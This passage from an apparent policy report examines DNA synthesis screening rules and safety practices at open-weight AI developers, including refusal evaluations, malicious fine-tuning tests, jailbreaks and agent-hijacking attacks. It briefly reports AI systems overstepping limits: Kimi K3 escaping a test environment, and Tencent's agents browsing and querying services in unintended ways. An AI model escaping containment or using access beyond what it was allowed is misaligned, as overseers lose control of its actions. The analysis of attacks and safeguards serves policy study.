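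The remaining firms have been much harder to bring in. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, put the members' market share at 80% some years later, which implies that about one order in five went unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Both figures can be right, because a few firms sell most of the DNA. Someone with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, although some firms outside the 69 may screen without advertising it.

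IGSC membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which most suppliers, including most IGSC members, filled orders that should have raised suspicion.

A DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders can charge less and deliver faster, and may attract the customers whom other suppliers question. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the consortium's protocol is useful but "largely an honor system", and asks Congress to make screening compulsory. Other DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI made the same request in an open letter in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Large suppliers would gain from a law that imposed their screening costs on smaller rivals. But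 Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that free screening software has greatly reduced those costs, and cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent.

Governments have begun to replace the honour system, mostly in part or on paper:

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on November 5, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, who must use certified suppliers |
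| California | State law since September 30 | Suppliers and equipment makers |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All firms that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers considering a law | Nobody yet |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetic modification | Nobody yet |

The penalties vary widely. A May version of the Californian bill set a fine of up to $1,000, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *AB 1864* (2026). That would hardly trouble a large company. The EU proposal allows fines of up to 5% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, or up to $10 million for a firm that takes in $200 million. It was still a proposal when an Austrian parliamentary committee debated it in October, OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports. In Britain, ministers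 were considering amending existing laws, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The American policy puts pressure on DNA suppliers through their customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers who want to sell to federally funded laboratories must screen every order with tested software, check who their customers are and report suspicious requests. A funded laboratory that buys from a supplier that doesn't meet these requirements can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

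In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think rules for selling there could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to comply too.

The November policy will probably reach fewer orders than that, because pharmaceutical companies and other privately funded buyers can still use any supplier. A firm with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen all of them, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes this will happen. NTI points out that nothing requires it, and that a firm with only privately funded customers has little reason to bear the cost. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap, but neither is law.

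### What does a free download lack?

The market route comes down to a comparison that each outside firm can make. Suppose a firm earns a yearly profit V, and a share m of it comes from the regulated market. If it ignores the rule, it has a chance d of being shut out of that market. It gains by complying when:

d × m × V > C

A foreign DNA supplier might make $10 million a year in profit, 35% of it from American buyers. If a rule covered all those buyers and regulators caught half of the firms that ignored it, the supplier's expected loss from ignoring it would be $1.75 million a year, so it should screen its orders if screening costs less than that. If the rule covered only federally funded laboratories, and they accounted for a third of the supplier's American sales, the expected loss would be about $580,000 a year.

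Four conditions helped a practice spread in these cases: outsiders wanted access to a market, others could see whether they complied, complying cost little, and those who refused faced sanctions. Each condition changes one side of the comparison. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Condition | Ozone chemicals | Carbon emissions | Synthetic DNA | Free open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
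| A market outsiders want | Yes, and it grew with membership | Yes, but often open to them without a carbon price | Yes, above all the American one | No income from the download itself |
| Visible compliance | Yes for the chemicals, no for goods made with them | Poor | Partly, through test orders | Partly before release, hardly afterwards |
| Cheap compliance | Yes, with substitutes and aid | Often not in heavy industry | Yes, with free software | Yes for some measures, impossible for others |
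| Sanctions on outsiders | Import and export bans | Few, apart from border charges | Loss of federally funded customers | Weak, because nobody has to import a product |

A developer that gives its model away and sells nothing else has no profits for a regulator to threaten, however large the market is. Many open-weight developers do sell something else, such as hosted access to the same model, and a regulator could threaten that income. But a European ban on the hosted service would not remove the free model weights from the internet.

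Sanctions are weak for a related reason. Refrigerators have to pass through a port, but anyone can copy a model from a server in another country. Governments can still punish companies that host the model or build products on it, much as the American DNA policy punishes buyers. Such penalties could influence a developer that wants respectable business customers, but not one that mainly wants prestige or has a government paying its costs.

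Visibility is less of a problem than it might seem, because outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. They can check whether it refuses dangerous requests or knows much virology, but they can't see whether the developer ran its own tests before release or what users do with their copies. Testing a model and filtering its training data cost little compared with training it, but no amount of money would let a developer monitor a copy on someone else's machine.

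A free download meets Bradford's last condition unusually well. A closed provider can easily apply stricter filters to European users than to everyone else, as the car maker does when making two versions is cheap. But once a developer publishes a model file, people everywhere can copy it. If the developer had left dangerous biology out of the training data to satisfy European customers, every copy would lack it too, unless the developer thought it worth training a second model for everyone else.

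## Do safety practices spread from closed developers to open-weight ones?

Some open-weight developers now use safety practices similar to those of closed companies. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot and Tencent said they had removed hacking material from their training data, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship model. It is less clear that they learned these practices from OpenAI and Anthropic, or that their models are much harder to misuse.

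An open-weight developer can publish safety policies and sign commitments. It can also test a model for misuse and change or delay the release if the results are bad. Or it can produce a safer model. These are different outcomes, though people often treat them as one. A company can write a policy and ignore it, or test a model carefully and publish it even though it is dangerous. Only a safer model, or a decision not to publish, reduces the harm that a blocked user can do after switching (p_o in the substitution formula).

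### How did OpenAI test gpt-oss?

OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, so its release of gpt-oss-120b showed what a closed developer does when it publishes weights. The company postponed the release in July 2025 for more testing. To simulate an attacker, its staff fine-tuned one version of the model to help as much as possible with biological threats, giving it web access, and another to hack as well as possible, using practice break-ins. They then compared both versions with other open and closed models.

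On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI acknowledged that the release could add to the biological abilities already available. It went ahead because it judged that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

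This was a marginal-risk judgement, and its baseline included models already close to expert level. Özcan and colleagues call the standard a moving target and object that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. The test was better than the standard because it measured what an attacker could get out of the released weights. The test was based on the assumption that people would remove the model's refusals, and they have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed.

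DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run tests privately. But gpt-oss was still the only case Casper and colleagues knew of in 2026, so other developers did not quickly follow OpenAI's example.

### Promises on paper

Written safety commitments spread earlier and faster. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhang describes these as if-then commitments, under which a company takes measures it has specified in advance if a model crosses a danger threshold. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic voluntary commitments. But The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June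 2026, despite its promise in Seoul.

The November 2026 framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI is a more serious document. Tse and colleagues take their danger thresholds from a companion framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. To decide how close a model is to them, a developer considers four things:

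- where and under what rules people will run the model
- who might misuse it, and with what resources
- what it can do after a capable attacker has fine-tuned it
- how well society could withstand the harm

The developer then puts the release in one of three zones. It can publish a green-zone model in full. For a yellow-zone model, it should release in stages, admit only approved users or offer hosted access while it decides whether to release the weights. It should suspend a red-zone release. Tse and colleagues want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because the developer cannot restrict access later. They also call worst-case tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions necessary, and cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as an example. A Chinese developer had at least written the method into its rulebook.

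The rulebook gives the company that applies it a lot of discretion. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four considerations, with no separate test for each, and no outsider can overrule the company's decision. They argue in their fourth consideration that the same model may be acceptable in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one, but people in both can download an open-weight model on the same day. A developer that took this seriously would have to set its threshold for the least prepared country its model could harm.

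The framework also omits loss of control from its list of risks that open release makes worse, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. They promise to add it if such evidence emerges.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, before the framework appeared, and Tse and colleagues present that release as an example of their approach. They mention vetted partners and safety evaluations but no test of a maliciously fine-tuned version. Their framework calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit when a release exceeds the best closed models. GLM-5.3 did so on one benchmark, according to Z.ai figures reported by Axios. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both at building exploits.

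### What would GLM-5.2 refuse?

Two independent evaluations of GLM-5.2 seem to contradict each other. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, which covered offensive hacking and biology that could be used for good or harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose.

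The two results are consistent, because CAISI also got no refusals when its tasks didn't state a purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to respond to stated intent.

CAISI did find some progress. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, though much more often than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also tried 31 public agent-hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in an email or document to take over an AI agent that reads it. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When attacks were tailored to each model, it resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as American closed models.

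Resistance to hijacking is likely to last after release, because an honest user has no reason to remove it. It protects the company running the model against outsiders, and business customers will pay for that. Refusals protect other people from the user, who can train the model to stop refusing. Z.ai may therefore have improved the kind of safety its customers want while doing little to prevent misuse.

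In its comparison with American models, CAISI tested those models with their outer filters switched on but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where Z.ai's hosted protections did not apply. This is the right comparison for misuse, since a criminal can get the same GLM-5.2 file, but it exaggerates how much more cautious the American models themselves are. The nonprofit Far.ai also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

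### The cutbacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at offensive hacking and better at defensive hacking. This was a new kind of evidence because the companies had changed the models, not only their policies.

Moonshot has given the most detail. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general programming skills. It said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes.

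The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%. But K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so its release gave attackers more help with hacking than they had before, though less than if Moonshot had filtered nothing. An attacker might also restore some of the missing skill by fine-tuning, especially since the model's general programming ability provides a good start. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

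Tencent took much the same approach with its Hy4 model. It trained Hy4 to find and fix flaws but left out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, as Sunil and Baptista report in Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Security teams use all three techniques, so leaving them out also makes the model less useful to defenders. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 was more useful for breaking into software, and they concluded that it could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments, according to the same article. The company promised to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety tests.

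Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, which is the most effective way to prevent downloads. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* says the company strengthened the model's security and promised smaller open versions.

| Release | Paperwork | Practice | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | OpenAI published its test and results | Staff fine-tuned it for misuse before release | Refusals easy to remove |
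| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | No safety framework | No developer results on safeguards | Refused some openly malicious requests; resisted hijacking |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Framework followed later | Partners tested it for two weeks before Z.ai published the weights | Stronger at hacking by design |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Stated aim for open releases | Moonshot filtered its training data | Weaker at hacking than it would have been, stronger than its predecessor |
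| Hy4 (November 2026) | Safety report promised | Tencent filtered its training data and tested for misuse | Only Tencent's own results |
| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Little detail | Alibaba withheld the weights | Nobody can download it |

GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can adopt a safety practice and increase the danger in the same release. Z.ai trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. It argued that defenders needed an "open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The two-week delay was a real precaution, whether or not Z.ai copied it from closed developers, but the model it released was much stronger at hacking.

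Ding and Anderson mention no similar change at DeepSeek, whose models hackers already favour. Moonshot's and Tencent's cutbacks reduce p_o only if the best remaining unfiltered model is clearly worse than their models would otherwise have been.

### Does copying a model copy its caution?

Some open-weight developers are suspected of training on the outputs of closed models, which could spread caution without anyone deciding to adopt it. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to the allegation. If Graphistry is right, SaferAI's results suggest that most of Claude's reluctance did not transfer to GLM-5.2.

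Experiments on older and smaller models give mixed evidence. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models picked up some of its polite behavior and their text became less toxic. But in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama 2 model that already refused harmful requests on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. After this training, the share of harmful test requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

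A student model learns from another model's answers. A developer who wants Claude's programming skill collects solved problems and has little reason to keep refusals. A filter outside the model also blocks some requests before Claude writes anything, which leaves no refusal to collect. The student therefore learns the skill with few examples of when to withhold it.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated training data. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, and harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or a closely matched base. Claude and Kimi do not share such a base, so the effect is unlikely to carry Anthropic's safety training to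 Moonshot's models.

None of these experiments tested distillation from a frontier closed model into a frontier Chinese one. They suggest that distillation can pass on a polite tone, but they give no reason to expect it to pass on reliable refusals. Developers' deliberate choices, such as Moonshot's filtering, seem far more important.

### From the July meetings to the October draft

The Chinese government had been discussing limits for months before the cutbacks. On July 7 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that officials considered making the theft or leak of model technology an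 offence under the National Security Law and restricting the funding of AI start-ups. Those two ideas are more about keeping valuable technology in China than preventing misuse.

No ban followed immediately, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 20 days after the report. In a speech between those dates, Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference to encourage open source, but also to strengthen risk awareness and keep AI controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as a sign that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control.

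Chinese legal scholars were arguing for "tiered governance", with stricter rules for more capable models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made to a court roundtable in May. Developers would only have to file ordinary open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core national security technology would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants an outright ban on publishing weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiered governance to the public.

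The Commerce Ministry's October 16 draft formally proposed part of this. Besides the licensing thresholds for large models, it would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that discover software flaws. It would also ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the ministry cited the danger of non-state attackers using such tools against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. ChinaTalk finds that explanation more convincing for the hacking controls than for those on large models, which it considers mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

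The draft might barely restrict open weights. The state-run newspaper Global Times reports in *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that, according to a ministry spokesperson, the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases. The spokesperson also said the government would automatically license exports for open-source development once a company registered them. ChinaTalk points out that the first exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft and planned to publish its weights by November 4, before the month-long public comment period ended. The timing is consistent with that incentive, though Moonshot may have chosen the date for other reasons.

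### Why did the companies change?

The Chinese developers' methods resemble American ones. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier is close to the standard that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. People also bring habits from previous employers, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. Tencent also tested Hy4 for biological misuse, a concern of American developers that is not among the ministry's reported reasons for its draft.

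Imitation explains the timing of the change less well. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in August 2025 and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, yet Z.ai and Moonshot still published GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that summer. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the public. This could suggest that the two models were not yet dangerous enough to withhold, but Z.ai cannot ban people who have downloaded GLM-5.2 the way Anthropic could ban an Opus 4.6 customer.

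Beijing may also have copied its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from American rules. The same number appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in California's law, and the ministry said it had referred to international practice. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so by October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. A ministry setting a limit specifically for Chinese models would probably have picked a lower number. But the draft controls exports, much as the American order of June 12 cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, so Beijing would have been copying a restriction on foreigners rather than a safety practice.

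The government's own interest in security explains more of the timing. The cutbacks became public just after a draft that singled out offensive hacking tools, and Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards such abilities as strategic assets. Moonshot can hardly have cleaned the training text of a three-trillion-parameter model in the week after the draft appeared, so if the draft influenced K3.1 Pro, Moonshot must have anticipated it. The July meetings could have been the warning, although neither Moonshot nor Tencent is among the companies that Reuters named.

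Filtering would also not exempt K3.1 Pro from the proposed licence, which applies to models above two trillion parameters regardless of how much hacking knowledge they contain. Filtering might help under the separate controls on hacking tools, or reassure officials who had not settled the final text.

Alibaba probably made its decision for a simpler reason, to earn more money. The company had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, a year before the draft (The Decoder, *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*). It has a large cloud business and aims to reach $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years (Jordamøn, 2026, *The open-source runway*). Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish everything and managers cared more about selling access. With Qwen 3.8, the company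 went back to publishing its largest models and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Alibaba has closed, opened and closed its flagship in little over a year, and may open it again.

Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the company switched to open weights after DeepSeek's R1 showed how famous an open release could make a company. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to be open to enter that market. Commercial motives can therefore lead to more open weights as easily as to fewer. They do not explain why Moonshot would make a model worse at something and still release it, unless cautious business customers now prefer such models.

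Incidents could have persuaded closed and open-weight developers to adopt safety practices at the same time. American models had broken into real systems over the summer, and Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it didn't attack outside companies. In October, CrowdStrike tied DeepSeek's models to attacks in 14 countries. That month Tencent also disclosed that AI agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, and researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud service had sought information from an Alibaba mapping service. The summer incidents came early enough to have influenced what Moonshot removed from its training data, but the October reports came too late.

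The evidence best fits the view that incidents and pressure from Beijing supplied most of the motive for adopting safety practices, American companies supplied the methods, and Alibaba closed its flagship model mainly for business reasons. If so, closed developers influence the others largely through what they reveal. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American laboratories would probably meet any extraordinary danger first, which would give Chinese officials time to react. Officials can use that time only if they hear about the danger. A rule requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to publish its test methods and report its accidents could therefore make Moonshot more careful, even though the rule wouldn't apply to Moonshot.

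### Which observation would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations predict different behaviour from here on.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Imitation of closed American companies | Filtering and misuse tests for biology, which Beijing has not asked for, and similar steps by open-weight developers outside China |
| Beijing's security interest | Similar cutbacks at DeepSeek and other large Chinese developers, concentrated on whatever the final rules cover |
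| Commercial reasons | Closed flagships at companies that sell cloud services, with few limits on what paying customers may do |
| Reaction to incidents | Cutbacks that follow attacks, in any country, and weaken when nothing has gone wrong for a while |

So far there is little evidence from outside China. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against written rules, but users can choose not to run it, and its release does not show that Mistral has removed anything from its own models.

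The final export rules should be the most informative test of why Moonshot and Tencent filter their models. If the ministry licenses open-source releases automatically and drops the controls on hacking tools, and the two companies then stop filtering, they were probably doing it for fear of losing a licence. If they continue, that fear was not the reason.

The smaller open versions of Qwen4 will be better evidence of Alibaba's safety practices than the flagship. Alibaba earns little directly from models that people download for free, so it has no commercial reason to spend effort removing hacking material from them. An outside evaluator could compare these models with the small Qwen models that Alibaba published before the summer, using the same hacking tasks after the same malicious fine-tuning.

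## Can governing only closed models increase total risk?

A rule for closed models increases total risk if it adds more harm elsewhere than it prevents, as the new OxyContin pill eventually seems to have done. Critics say such rules push users to where they are harder to monitor, take tools away from defenders, and give companies reasons to cut safety work. The support for these claims ranges from a well-described incident to pure speculation.

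### Does restriction push people out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access to AI without offering a governed alternative moves people from auditable services to uses that almost nobody can audit. Some would use AI secretly at work, and others would turn to foreign providers or run models on their own machines.

Gomes offers four indicators that this is already happening:

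- Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.
- Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers.
- In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

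None of these shows that safeguards on a closed model drove anyone to an open one. The smuggling shows that people evade controls on hardware. The number of models and the spread of local software show that switching is possible, but people also choose open models for their price and privacy. The Gartner result may even show people turning to closed models. An employee who secretly uses a public chatbot is evading the employer's ban, and is probably sending company data to a closed provider such as OpenAI.

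Gomes also argues against restricting open-weight models, which would stay available if only closed models were governed. One of Gomes's main concerns is countries without the hardware to train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A ministry in one of the other countries could still download an open-weight model if the law applied only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

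The argument about visibility is still relevant to attackers, because a provider can learn about them only while they use its service. Suppose a provider answers every request but monitors its users, and this stops a share m of attackers before they do harm. The provider then starts refusing attackers, and a share s of them switch to an open model that nobody monitors. If p_o is the harm per attacker with the open model, and p_c is the harm with the closed one before monitoring, refusing them increases total harm only if:

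s × p_o > (1 − m) × p_c

If half the attackers switch to an open model that is half as harmful, refusals increase total risk only if monitoring alone would have stopped more than 75% of the attackers. If all of them switch, the threshold is 50%. If all of them switch and the open model is just as harmful as the closed one, refusals increase total risk even if monitoring would have stopped only a few attackers.

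Real monitoring probably stops far fewer than half. The rocket builders in Yemen, for example, finished their offline toolkit before Anthropic banned them. Being able to see what users ask is therefore a reason for providers to keep logs and share what they learn with investigators, but a weak reason to answer dangerous requests.

### What did users do when Fable 5 disappeared?

A US export order of June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which accidentally created a test of displacement. Fable 5 had been out for three days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced Fable's return on July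 1.

If losing a closed model pushes people towards open ones, some of Fable's users should have switched. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and examined their pull requests (proposed code changes) on the public site GitHub. Anthropic's programming agent can label each pull request with the Claude model that helped with it.

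While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the Claude-labelled requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Most of the visible switching was therefore to another closed model from the same company.

The programmers also lost little by switching. They opened about five pull requests a day both before Fable's release and during the suspension. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted into a project within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Someone who can do the same work with Opus 4.8 has little reason to set up a downloaded model.

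The labels cannot show whether programmers switched to GLM or GPT. Of the 253 who opened requests during the suspension, only 84 opened any with a Claude label. The labelled share of all their requests fell from 16.5% in Fable's first three days to 6.7% during the suspension. But it had also been 6.7% before Fable came out, so the programmers may have gone back to their usual habits.

Data from OpenRouter cover some of what the labels miss. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic's share of the text sent to models on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while the share sent to Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

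The figures do not support that conclusion. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began, and a good, cheap model would have attracted users anyway. GLM also did not start from zero, since it had about 2% of traffic in early June according to the post's own daily figures. MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose models were not suspended, lost 4.3 points in the same two weeks, more than Anthropic's 3.1. Anthropic's traffic at the end of June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out.

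Users had also been moving to other models long before the suspension. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, notes that Chinese companies already made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week before his article. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Traffic to these models still nearly tripled because total traffic grew almost eightfold.

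The suspension is therefore weak evidence against a large, immediate move to open-weight models by ordinary users. It is much weaker evidence about criminals. Only two models were suspended, and a programmer could get nearly the same help from Opus 4.8. If a law made every closed provider refuse help with hacking, an attacker would have no closed model to switch to, and an open one would look more attractive.

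The lasting damage may be a loss of trust. Analysts told Gordon that companies and governments would look for alternatives they could not suddenly lose, including Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai made the same point in its marketing, and its shares rose more than 30% in a day. These predictions are plausible, but 19 days was too short to test them. They are a better argument against sudden shutdowns than against safety tests or incident reports, which do not cut off ordinary customers.

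### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how companies' responses to a rule could make products less safe. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it, for example into a medical assistant. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue. The developer brings the product to safety level β₀, and the specialist can raise it to β₁.

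In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to final safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of its own contribution. Their profits are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. The table gives the outcomes when r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally.

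| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.40, developer only | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each do half the safety work. When the law requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.40, the developer knows the specialist must reach it even without the developer's help. The developer therefore stops spending on safety and still collects half the revenue. The product meets the legal minimum but is less safe than it was before the law.

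A rule for the specialist alone backfires only if the minimum is weak but not too weak, which with these numbers means between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Above it, the law requires more safety than the companies would have chosen themselves.

Rules for both companies can make the product safer and increase both companies' profits. Each would gain if both did more to make it safe, but without a law, neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so.

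The partial rule in this model covers one link in a single supply chain, whereas governing only closed models covers OpenAI but not its competitor Moonshot. The model has no competing developer outside the rules for users to switch to. Its closest equivalent to regulating OpenAI is the rule that covers only the developer, which makes the product safer.

The warning applies more directly to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. If a hospital had to make its assistant safe but the developer of the underlying model had no duties, the developer might leave the safety work to the hospital. The theoretical model also fits accidents better than misuse, because it assumes that customers pay for safety, as a hospital will for an assistant that makes fewer mistakes. A fraudster will not pay extra for an AI model that refuses to write scam emails.

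The backfire also disappears under different assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer supplying several companies that compete with each other. In this model, setting a minimum safety level for either the developer or its customers increases investment in safety. Strict rules still reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market. The model covers ordinary failures, such as unqualified legal advice, but excludes catastrophes.

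We can't tell from either model whether Moonshot would become less careful if the law made OpenAI more careful. The filtering at Moonshot and Tencent in the autumn is some evidence that it would not, though rules for American companies probably did not cause the filtering.

### Defenders whom safeguards turn away

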